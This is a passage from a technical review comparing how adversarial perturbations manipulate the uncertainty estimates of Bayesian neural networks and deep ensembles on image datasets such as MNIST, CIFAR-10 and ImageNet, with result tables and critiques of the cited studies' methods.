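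Arce and colleagues call the attack in the last row PGD+, but its second stage raises entropy, whereas the second stage of the original PGD+ lowers it. Raising the entropy of a misclassified image moves it back towards the decision boundary, and many images probably crossed back to the correct class. That would explain why accuracy was 53% after the combined attack and 6% after the label attack alone. The 53% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network resists the original PGD+.

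The same paper also reports a selective prediction test with photographs of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The attacker made the network misclassify the digits and raised its uncertainty about them, while lowering the entropy of its predictions on the clothing. The system kept the half of the images with the lowest entropy, and the undefended network's accuracy on that half again dropped quickly as the attack budget grew.

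### Two attacks on regression networks

Arce and colleagues attacked a wine-quality network with a single hidden layer of three units and weights sampled by a form of HMC. The attack aimed to double the mean of the predictive distribution and quadruple its variance. A perturbation of length 0.7 raised both, and increased the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

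In the framework paper, Arce and colleagues attacked only the uncertainty of a variational network that predicts wine quality, trying to raise its predictive entropy with a budget of 2. The root mean square error rose from 0.75 to 15.63, although quality scores in the data run only from 3 to 8. The negative log-likelihood rose from 1.16 to 185. For a Gaussian prediction, it would have been about 4.2 if the predicted spread had grown in line with the errors. The attack mostly moved the mean, so the network made large errors with too much confidence.

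### Four inference methods on unfamiliar images

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, parameter-space variational inference (the mean-field method) and function-space variational inference. They used small four-layer convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a larger standard architecture that is too big for HMC.

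The unfamiliar half of each test set consisted of clothing for the networks trained on digits, digits for those trained on clothing, and house numbers for those trained on CIFAR-10. The attack lowered the predictive entropy of this half only. It drew ten samples of the weights at each step and could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives average selective accuracy in percent.

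| Training data | Method | No attack | One step | 40 steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Parameter-space variational | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
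| FashionMNIST | Parameter-space variational | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space variational | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

On clean images, the MNIST networks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, scoring near the measure's maximum, which is not much above 84%. Random noise of similar size to the attack changed no score in the table by more than about three points, so the damage came from the perturbation's direction rather than its size.

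The CIFAR-10 scores after 40 steps are about as bad as this attack can make them. If every altered house number had lower entropy than every CIFAR-10 image, a network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would score 14.7% with the CIFAR-10 images ranked at random, and 15.5% with all the misclassified ones ranked as most uncertain. The measured scores of 15.2% to 15.3% fall in this range. The same networks ranked their own mistakes well on clean test sets, so the attack must have reversed the order of the two groups almost completely. A system that rejected the most uncertain half would have rejected nearly all the CIFAR-10 images and kept the house numbers.

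The one-step attack on CIFAR-10 lowered the scores by only two to six points, which on its own would suggest that all three methods were robust.

HMC did much better than the other methods, but it still lost more than 30 points on both datasets. Its scores of 47.2% and 45.1% are slightly below what a random ordering would give, so after the attack its entropy was almost useless for identifying unfamiliar images. For the other methods, the attack reversed the ordering, so unfamiliar images tended to have lower entropy than familiar ones.

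The HMC network may not be fully comparable with the others. Feng and colleagues write that they used 10,000 training images to save memory, discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100. They report about 96% accuracy on MNIST for this network, but their results table lists 99.3%. If the HMC network in the comparison was trained on only a sixth of the MNIST training images and the others on all of them, some of the difference could come from the amount of data rather than the inference method.

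### Adversarial images mixed with clean ones

Feng and colleagues also tested whether predictive entropy could pick out adversarial images of the familiar kind from an equal number of clean ones. Here PGD attacked only the label, while PGD+ went on to lower the entropy. On entirely clean test sets, average selective accuracy was between 98.6% and 100%. The scores on the mixed sets, in percent, were:

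| Training data | Method | One step | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Parameter-space variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Parameter-space variational | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
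| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The label attack alone pushed every score below 50%, except HMC's on MNIST. Accuracy under PGD was below 1% on MNIST and between 4% and 7% on the other two datasets. The wrong predictions were also mostly more confident than the correct predictions on clean images.

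Attacking the entropy as well lowered the scores of the two variational networks on MNIST by a further 15 and 21 points. Elsewhere the further drop was smaller, and in two cases PGD+ was slightly less damaging than PGD. For dropout on MNIST, the score was 2.7 points higher after PGD+ than after PGD. The second stage may have returned some images to the correct class. An evaluator who reports only PGD+ could therefore miss the worst case.

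Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods fail and come close to the minimum score fairly describes most of the table, but not HMC on MNIST. HMC scored 60.2% there, so its entropy still ranked errors better than chance after a direct attack with a large budget. Its average negative log-likelihood on MNIST under PGD+ was 4.45, compared with 10.0 to 10.8 for the other three methods, so its wrong answers were also less confident. On FashionMNIST, HMC's score of 41.3% was below chance.

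They also describe function-space inference as more robust than dropout and parameter-space inference on ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 scores give this little support. The three methods are within 0.4 points of one another under PGD+, and dropout has the best score under PGD. On unfamiliar images, the gap is about 0.1 points. On the smaller networks, function-space inference has the lowest score of all four methods against PGD+ and against the 40-step attack on unfamiliar images.

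All these results come from one budget per dataset. At smaller budgets, Feng and colleagues measured only accuracy, and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. They left the effect of the budget on detection to future work, so their study does not show how small a change can reverse the entropy ranking. The experiment with letters suggests that a much smaller change can do serious damage to a tiny network, since its L2 budget was 0.5, while the MNIST budget here allows an L2 change of up to 8.4.

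### Whether uncertainty is easier to raise or to lower

Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise entropy than to lower it, but they raised it on digits and lowered it on letters, so the two tasks differed in both images and direction. The digits started with entropy near zero and could gain up to 2.30 nats. The letters started with higher entropy, which left less room to raise it. The attack could make a digit uncertain by moving it toward one decision boundary, but to lower a letter's entropy it had to move the letter away from every boundary at once.

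Lowering entropy is not difficult in general. Feng and colleagues used much larger budgets to lower it on unfamiliar images until the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images reversed on all three datasets. They did not try to raise the entropy of familiar images, because lowering it on unfamiliar ones was enough.

A study of calibration came to the opposite conclusion. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, found over-confidence easier to induce than under-confidence. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with no ensemble or Bayesian inference. For over-confidence they used a standard PGD label attack. For under-confidence they minimised

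−ln p(y) + λ · (cross-entropy to the uniform distribution)

where y is the true class and λ is 5. The first term keeps the label correct and the second flattens the prediction. They scored both attacks by average confidence minus accuracy, so that positive values mean over-confidence. The label attack reached 0.85 with a budget of 0.02 per pixel value. The under-confidence attack reached −0.69 with a budget of 0.03.

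This score favours the label attack. Suppose a network has 94% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.94. If an attack makes every label wrong and leaves the confidence exactly as it was, the score goes from 0 to 0.94. It can thus rise almost to its maximum without any increase in confidence. The under-confidence attack has a lower ceiling, because its loss is smallest when the true class has a probability of

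(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ) = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25

for ten classes. Even with perfect accuracy, the score at that point is −0.75, so the attack achieved about 92% of what its own loss aims for. Cheng and colleagues show that labels are easy to change, which is a different matter from confidence being easier to raise than to lower. Their paper is also an unfinished draft in which two of the results tables are empty.

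Obadinma and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, again on single ordinary networks. They selected test images with a confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, and tried to move it ten points up or down without changing the label. The attacker could not see the weights and had to query the model repeatedly, so the number of queries measures the effort. Lowering confidence took fewer queries on average in all 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and starting confidence. The results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, were:

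| Network | Starting confidence | Queries to lower it | Queries to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Vision transformer | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

However, when a probability is already high, raising it by ten percentage points takes a larger change in the network's scores than lowering it by ten. The log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), measure that change. Going from 80% to 90% changes them by 0.81, which is 1.5 times the change of 0.54 from 80% to 70%, and the attack on the ResNet needed 1.5 times as many queries. Going from 90% to 99% changes them three times as much as going from 90% to 80%, and the attack needed 4.3 times as many queries. Much of the ResNet's asymmetry could therefore come from the probability scale, but the gap for the vision transformer is far too large for that explanation.

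For ordinary classifiers that start out fairly confident, the evidence suggests that raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. How much easier depends on the architecture and the starting confidence. For Bayesian networks, the only comparison of the two directions is between digits and letters. A clearer test would attack each image in a set with intermediate entropy in both directions, using the same budget.

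## Results of attacks on deep ensembles and direct comparisons

On unaltered images, deep ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods on calibration, accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), although the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Results under attack are less consistent. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods compared. The only variational method in either study was Monte Carlo dropout.

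### Ensembles of different sizes on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet50 networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their attack takes one step per image, lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones without changing any predicted label. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in the white-box tests; a lower area is better. The percentages show where each area lies between the best (0%) and worst (100%) possible for a model with the same accuracy, using the earlier formulas.

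| Model | No attack | Step 0.00005 | Step 0.0005 | Step 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 0.070 (7%) | 0.086 (10%) | 0.269 (43%) | 0.555 (95%) |
| Three | 0.065 (7%) | 0.074 (9%) | 0.177 (28%) | 0.533 (94%) |
| Five | 0.064 (7%) | 0.071 (8%) | 0.155 (24%) | 0.523 (93%) |
| Ten | 0.063 (7%) | 0.069 (8%) | 0.134 (20%) | 0.511 (91%) |

All four models start at 7% before the attack. At a step of 0.0005, the attack moves the single network almost halfway to the worst possible ranking, but moves the ensemble of ten only a fifth of the way. At 0.005, the ensemble's advantage nearly disappears. Galil and El-Yaniv note that the ensembles' area grows about eightfold at this step, but the single network's area grows by about the same factor.

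Ensembles clearly help at a budget of 0.0005, but an attack that small is hard to use in practice. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 256 levels, so the smallest change it can hold is 1/255, or 0.0039. Rounding to those levels removes a change of 0.0005, so the attacker would have to feed unrounded values to the model. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested 0.005, which survives rounding, but no white-box budget between the two, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's advantage remains at a change of exactly one level.

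At a budget of 0.005, the ensembles kept a slightly better ranking even though the attack changed the inputs more for the ensemble of ten than for the single network. The attack shrinks its step whenever the label would change, and the average step was 0.0033 for the ensemble of ten and 0.0022 for the single network. A multi-step attack might still remove the ensembles' advantage. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest such an attack as an improvement, partly because their single step often leaves much of the budget unused.

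### Attacks through substitute networks

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked the ensemble of five without access to its weights, using only its predicted labels. They computed the change on two kinds of substitute: other ResNet50 networks, and a mixed group of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks. With a starting step of 0.005, the area rose from 0.064 to 0.279 with the ResNet50 substitute and to 0.182 with the mixed one. The area reached 0.437 for a single ResNet50 attacked through ten other ResNet50 networks.

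Those ten networks also served as the substitute for attacks on single networks of other architectures. These other architectures did much better than the single ResNet50. EfficientNetB0 is the most useful comparison because its accuracy of 77.7% is almost the same as the ensemble's 77.6%, so the two models have nearly the same best and worst possible areas. Its area was 0.185 at a starting step of 0.005 and 0.301 at 0.05, compared with 0.182 and 0.291 for the ensemble when attacked through the mixed substitute.

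The ensemble of five networks had a clear advantage over a single network when the substitute had the same architecture as the target, but did little better when the architectures differed. This comparison is rough because both the targets and the substitutes differ, and Galil and El-Yaniv did not attack a single ResNet50 through the mixed group.

### Dropout under the same attack

Galil and El-Yaniv tested dropout on MobileNetV2 and VGG16, not on ResNet50, so their results do not allow a direct comparison between dropout and the ensemble, but they do show how much each method improves on a single network with the same architecture. The table gives the white-box areas for the stronger of their two attacks on dropout, which follows the gradient of the class probability with dropout switched off.

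| Model | No attack | Step 0.0005 | Step 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, no dropout | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 |
| VGG16, no dropout | 0.081 | 0.362 | 0.572 |
| VGG16, 30 dropout passes | 0.086 | 0.334 | 0.503 |

At a step of 0.0005, dropout reduces the area by 8% to 9%, while five ResNet50 networks reduce it by 42% compared with one. The standard versions of MobileNetV2 and VGG16 apply dropout only in their last few layers, so the forward passes share most of their computation. Networks with dropout throughout might behave differently. Dropout helps about as little against attacks made through substitute networks, lowering the area by 10% for MobileNetV2 and 9% for VGG16 at a starting step of 0.005.

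The VGG16 scores at a step of 0.005 are erratic, possibly because the attack drives many entropies so close to zero that tiny numerical differences determine their ranking. Under the same attack, the area was 0.408 with ten passes and 0.503 with 30, although the average negative log-likelihood hardly changed. When the attack targeted the predictive entropy directly, the area was instead higher with ten passes (0.521) than with 30 (0.434). Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that more passes weaken the direct attack, but their evidence is mainly that one VGG16 result. At a step of 0.0005, the direct attack did slightly more damage with 30 passes than with ten on both networks.

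Galil and El-Yaniv also used the variance across ten dropout passes, a measure of disagreement, as the uncertainty score, but this offered no protection. For MobileNetV2, the attack raised the area from 0.120 to 0.371 at a step of 0.0005, compared with 0.095 to 0.343 for predictive entropy with the same number of passes. Following the gradient of the variance itself was less effective, raising the area to 0.322. They did not score their ensembles by variance, so this result covers only dropout.

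### Making unfamiliar images acceptable

Zeng and colleagues attacked deep ensembles on out-of-distribution inputs. They trained small LeNet-5 networks on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then lowered the uncertainty on letters and house numbers, respectively. Their study also included DUQ, which compares an image's features with a typical feature vector for each class, and DUE and SNGP, which put a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) on top of a network's features. It did not include variational networks or dropout.

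The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each model rejected because its highest class probability was below 0.9. An ideal model would reject all of them. The column headings after "none" give the attack budget per pixel value.

| Model | Letters: none | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | House numbers: none | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44 | 26 | 22 | 21 | 53 | 39 or 43 | 59 | 76 |
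| Ensemble, weaker adversarial training | 60 | 44 | 40 | 41 | 93 | 65 | 48 | 42 |
| Ensemble, stronger adversarial training | 65 | 52 | 47 | 57 | 98 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 48 | 40 | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

(Zeng and colleagues give two values for the ordinary ensemble at a budget of 0.016.)

Before the attack, the ordinary ensemble already wrongly accepted more than half of the letters and almost half of the house numbers. At the smallest attack budgets, it accepted 74% of the letters and about 60% of the house numbers. Its mean entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.26 nats on letters and from 0.45 to 0.34 nats on house numbers. SNGP's mean entropy fell much more, from 1.04 to 0.04 nats on house numbers.

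However, the ensembles probably faced a weaker attack. Some of them had one-step adversarial training, so Zeng and colleagues used a one-step attack on all the ensembles to keep the comparison fair. Their table captions describe ten steps for every model, but the ordinary ensemble's results on house numbers look like those of a single step that is too long. As the budget grew from 0.016 to 0.063, the ensemble's entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.68 nats, higher than without an attack, and it rejected more images. A larger budget cannot make a well-run attack less effective, because an attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 0.063 could still use the perturbation found at 0.016. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that each dataset has its own best budget.

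The ordinary ensemble's 76% rejection rate is therefore not evidence that it is robust, or that it is more robust than the adversarially trained ensembles, which rejected 42% and 70% at the same budget. One-step attacks can severely understate the damage, as the earlier comparison of four inference methods on CIFAR-10 showed.

Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty only on the unfamiliar images. Their results show how many of these exceeded a fixed uncertainty threshold, but not whether the ensemble's uncertainty was still higher on them than on digits or CIFAR-10 images.

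### Five-member ensembles against dropout on CIFAR-10

Ledda and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles and dropout on the same architectures. They trained ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and built one five-member ensemble for each architecture. They also trained networks with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For dropout injection, they added dropout at test time to a network trained without it. All their dropout networks have noise throughout, which makes this a better test of dropout than the one on ImageNet.

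Ledda and colleagues ran the minimum variance, auto-target and stabilising attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel value. Each attack took 150 steps of 0.002, for a total of 0.3. This is almost ten times the largest budget, so the attacks had ample room to search. For dropout, they averaged each step over 30 random passes and measured the resulting uncertainty with 100 passes.

On the dropout networks, the stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks. The minimum variance attack worked relatively well on injected dropout, and the auto-target attack worked relatively well on dropout used in training. Injected dropout started with a higher variance, which was harder to bring to zero, but Ledda and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two kinds of dropout overall. Neither the minimum variance attack nor the stabilising attack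 reduced accuracy.

The ensembles started with about the same uncertainty as the networks trained with dropout but lost more of it under attack. At a budget of 8/255, every attack cut the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10⁻⁴ for the networks trained with dropout. The ensemble's entropy also fell considerably. This result surprised Ledda and colleagues, who concluded that the deep ensemble was the least robust method in their study.

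The attack on the ensemble probably also required less computation. If each step used all five members once, the attacker computed 750 gradients per image, compared with 4,500 for dropout.

### What the hundredfold gap in variance means

The ensemble's variance ended up about a hundred times lower than that of dropout, but this does not mean that the ensemble's predictions were a hundred times easier to manipulate. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and the log-odds of its preferred class vary from pass to pass with a standard deviation s. If p is the typical probability of that class, the predictive variance is roughly

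2 · ( p (1 − p) s )²

With s = 0.5, a variance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a probability of about 98.6%, and a variance of 10⁻⁶ to about 99.9%. A system that accepts every prediction with a probability above 90% would accept both. Variance falls very quickly once all members become confident, so two tiny variances can differ by a large factor even when the confidences are close.

An average variance of 10⁻⁴ could also come from a few images on which the attack failed. If one image in a thousand kept a variance of 0.1 and the others had none, the mean would be 10⁻⁴, and nearly every dropout prediction would look as certain as the ensemble's.

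The figure also depends on how dropout works. The attack on an ensemble adjusts the image to the same five networks that later score it, while dropout scores the image with new random passes that the attacker never saw. As long as randomly dropping units changes the output, some variance remains even when every pass confidently predicts the same class. A system with a very low variance threshold could use this variance to flag the image, but the variance does not show that the ranking of images by uncertainty has survived.

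This test used ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The networks presumably classified most of them correctly, and lowering the uncertainty of a correct prediction does little harm.

Ledda and colleagues ran no under-confidence attacks, so their experiment provides no evidence about which method's uncertainty is easier for an attacker to raise. A method whose uncertainty is hard to lower might still be vulnerable to attacks that raise it.

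The results also don't show how ensembles compare with variational networks in general, since a mean-field network learns how much each weight varies and may end up with much more or less randomness than dropout. The study used only one ensemble per architecture, so it can't show how much the result would vary between independently trained ensembles.

### Unfamiliar images and the order of rejection

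Ledda and colleagues' test with unfamiliar images is more relevant to what users would experience. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and used the minimum variance and stabilising attacks to lower the uncertainty on the CIFAR-100 images. They then rejected the most uncertain images and plotted accuracy on the rest.

Every prediction for a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so even a network that classified all 600 CIFAR-10 images correctly would start at 40% accuracy. If it ranked all the CIFAR-100 images as more uncertain than all the CIFAR-10 images, rejecting the most uncertain 60% would raise accuracy to 100%. If the order were reversed, rejecting the most uncertain 40% would reduce accuracy to zero.

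On clean images, all the methods detected the unfamiliar inputs adequately. Detection got worse as the attack budget grew, and eventually the methods rejected CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 ones. At 8/255, the stabilising attack completely broke "the other techniques", by which Ledda and colleagues presumably mean the ensemble and injected dropout. Against dropout used in training, the minimum variance attack was less effective than the stabilising attack. Ledda and colleagues cite these experiments when they call dropout the most robust of the methods.

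The curves therefore show a difference in the same direction as the variance figures, but it appears smaller. Ledda and colleagues did not summarize the curves with a score such as average selective accuracy, and it is not known how large a gap in ranking corresponds to the hundredfold gap in variance. Dropout is also vulnerable to attacks of this size. In the earlier comparison of inference methods, one such attack on a ResNet-18 with dropout reversed the ranking almost completely.

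Ledda and colleagues suggest that more members could make an ensemble more robust, though this would take more computation. The ImageNet results support this at a step of 0.0005, where going from three members to ten reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.177 to 0.134. At a step of 0.005, the same increase reduced it only from 0.533 to 0.511.

Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, using a ResNet18 to extract the features. Small perturbations quickly damaged its ranking of the mixed images, but accuracy did not fall to zero at larger budgets. They suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move close to a class's typical features. Another possible explanation is that the attack took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and could not use most of an 8/255 budget.

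### Why the two main studies disagree

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are compatible because the two studies used different baselines and measures. Galil and El-Yaniv compared each method with a single network and measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, without a single softmax network as a baseline, and mainly measured how far the uncertainty fell. An ensemble could improve on a single network and still lose more variance than dropout.

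The attacks also differ. The ImageNet attack took a single step, which raised or lowered confidence depending on whether the prediction was correct. The CIFAR-10 attack took up to 150 steps and only lowered uncertainty. Its budget per pixel value was six times the largest white-box step used against the ImageNet ensembles. At that largest step, the ensemble's advantage over a single network on ImageNet was already shrinking, so it may have vanished at the budgets used on CIFAR-10.

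### An ensemble and a low-rank variational network in one paper

Arce and colleagues come closest to comparing the two families directly. They attacked the low-rank variational network trained on digits, described earlier, and used their point attack on the entropy of a deep ensemble. Their supplement presents the ensemble result as a plot, with two sentences on the method and no numerical comparison with the variational network. They draw conclusions about vulnerability only for variational networks. The test shows that the same algorithm can be applied to both families, but not which family is more vulnerable to it.

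The plot's caption labels the attacked quantity "expected entropy", which probably means the entropy of the averaged prediction, not the average of the members' entropies. Arce and colleagues use the same term for the variational experiment, where they describe predictive entropy in the text and the attack steers the average class probabilities towards a target.

### Results side by side

The table below lists the main results for ensembles and the closest comparisons within each study. "Both" means the attack raised uncertainty on correct predictions and lowered it on wrong ones. Budgets are per pixel value.

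| Study | Model | Direction | Budget | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | One ResNet50 | Both | 0.0005 | Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.070 to 0.269 |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Five ResNet50s | Both | 0.0005 | Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.064 to 0.155 |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | MobileNetV2 | Both | 0.0005 | Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.090 to 0.377 |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | MobileNetV2 with dropout | Both | 0.0005 | Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.095 to 0.343 |
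| Zeng and colleagues | Ensemble trained on digits | Lower | 0.1 | Letters rejected | 44% to 26% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.016 | House numbers rejected | 53% to 39% or 43% |
| Ledda and colleagues | Five ResNet18s | Lower | 8/255 | Variance on CIFAR-10 | Falls to about 10⁻⁶ |
| Ledda and colleagues | ResNet18 trained with dropout | Lower | 8/255 | Variance on CIFAR-10 | Falls to about 10⁻⁴ |
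| Ledda and colleagues | Five ResNet18s | Lower, on CIFAR-100 images | 8/255 | Order of rejection | CIFAR-10 images rejected first |
| Arce and colleagues | Deep ensemble | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | Entropy | Plotted, without a numerical comparison |

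## Why the two families might differ

No published experiment has isolated the reason an ensemble and a variational network might respond differently to an attack on their uncertainty estimates. Plausible explanations involve the models themselves, the attack, or the scale of the outputs. Existing results allow a partial test of each explanation.

### How much the members differ

A perturbation that changes one member's prediction may do little to another's. For a small perturbation of L2 length ε, the largest possible change in an objective is about ε times the length of its gradient. An attack on an averaged prediction therefore depends on how well the members' gradients line up. Suppose M members have gradients of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is ρ. The average gradient is then shorter than a single member's by the factor

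√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

With five members and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 0.53, so the attacker needs about 1.9 times the budget for the same effect. Adding more members never lowers the factor below √ρ, which is 0.32 here.

| Cosine ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
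| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For an L-infinity budget, the relevant measure of the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which shrinks by roughly the same factor when many pixels contribute.

If this is what separates the models, an ensemble under attack should behave like a single network facing a smaller budget. Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box results on ImageNet fit this well. At a step of 0.0005, the area under the risk-coverage curve rose by 0.199 for one network. For ensembles of three, five and ten, it rose 0.56, 0.46 and 0.36 times as much, close to the 0.59, 0.46 and 0.34 that the formula gives with ρ = 0.02. The match may be partly luck, since the area need not grow in proportion to the change in confidence. At ten times that step, the ensembles kept only a slight advantage, as expected if diversity only shrinks the effective budget.

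The gradients of separately trained networks stay partly aligned because the networks learn many of the same features from the same images. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.185 between the gradients of the models used to compute an attack, and 0.024 between their gradients and those of held-out targets. For comparison, two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, so their gradients could be more alike than those of unrelated models.

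Attacks that transfer between networks are further evidence of shared features. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained two five-member ensembles with no network in common, computed label attacks on one and applied them to the other. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, the most damaging attack cut the second ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.9% to 8.6%. They also found that an ensemble made a better substitute than a single network. The formula suggests that this is because averaging removes what is peculiar to each network and keeps what they share. If ρ is 0.1 between single networks, the average gradients of two separate five-member ensembles have a cosine of 0.36.

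*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine similarity between gradients almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred between different arrangements of one defence. But a gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to an image, and gradients that are at right angles there may line up further away. *TRS* (2021) therefore proves low transfer only for models that are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes.

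### Ensembles trained to be diverse

If diversity protects an ensemble, training its members to be more diverse should protect it better. Kariyappa and Qureshi added a penalty for aligned gradients to the training loss. Under the most damaging transferred attack at a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about five points. At a budget of 0.09, accuracy under attack rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%. They considered only attackers without access to the weights.

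Diverse ensembles have done badly in white-box tests. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang and colleagues (2019) trained ensemble members to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. Attacks then transferred less well between members, and the paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced that accuracy to zero in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original attack had taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three random restarts lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves back along the decision boundary fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

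Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles with perturbations of at most 0.031. In one, each network learned to split the classes into two groups in a different way, and accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. In the other, three networks used different numerical precision, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand direct attacks.

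These were all label attacks, but they suggest that diversity modestly increases the budget an attack needs. Diversity cannot explain why Ledda and colleagues' ensembles lost more variance than dropout on CIFAR-10, because it should have helped the ensembles. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experimenter could train a pool of networks, measure the cosines between their gradients, and assemble ensembles of five with the same accuracy and clean entropy but different average cosines. If the hypothesis is right, the smallest budget that brings entropy to a fixed level should be inversely proportional to the factor in the table.

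### One region of weight space or several

The variational objective may limit diversity. Training minimises the divergence from the approximation q to the posterior, which is large when q gives weight to networks that fit the data badly. Suppose the posterior consists of K equally likely regions that lie far apart, and q matches one of them exactly. The divergence is then only ln K, or 6.9 nats for a thousand regions. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover two regions would put much of its weight on the poor networks between them, which could make the divergence far larger. Variational training therefore tends to settle in one region, while separate random starts usually lead an ensemble's members to different ones.

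Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much their predictions disagreed on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, using a measure proportional to mutual information. Five separately trained networks scored 0.384. Five draws from a low-rank Gaussian around one trained network scored 0.087, and five from a Gaussian with independent weights scored 0.034. Separately trained networks also combined accuracy and diversity better, and this advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks. The two families could therefore differ more on ImageNet than on the small datasets used for most of the attack results on variational networks.

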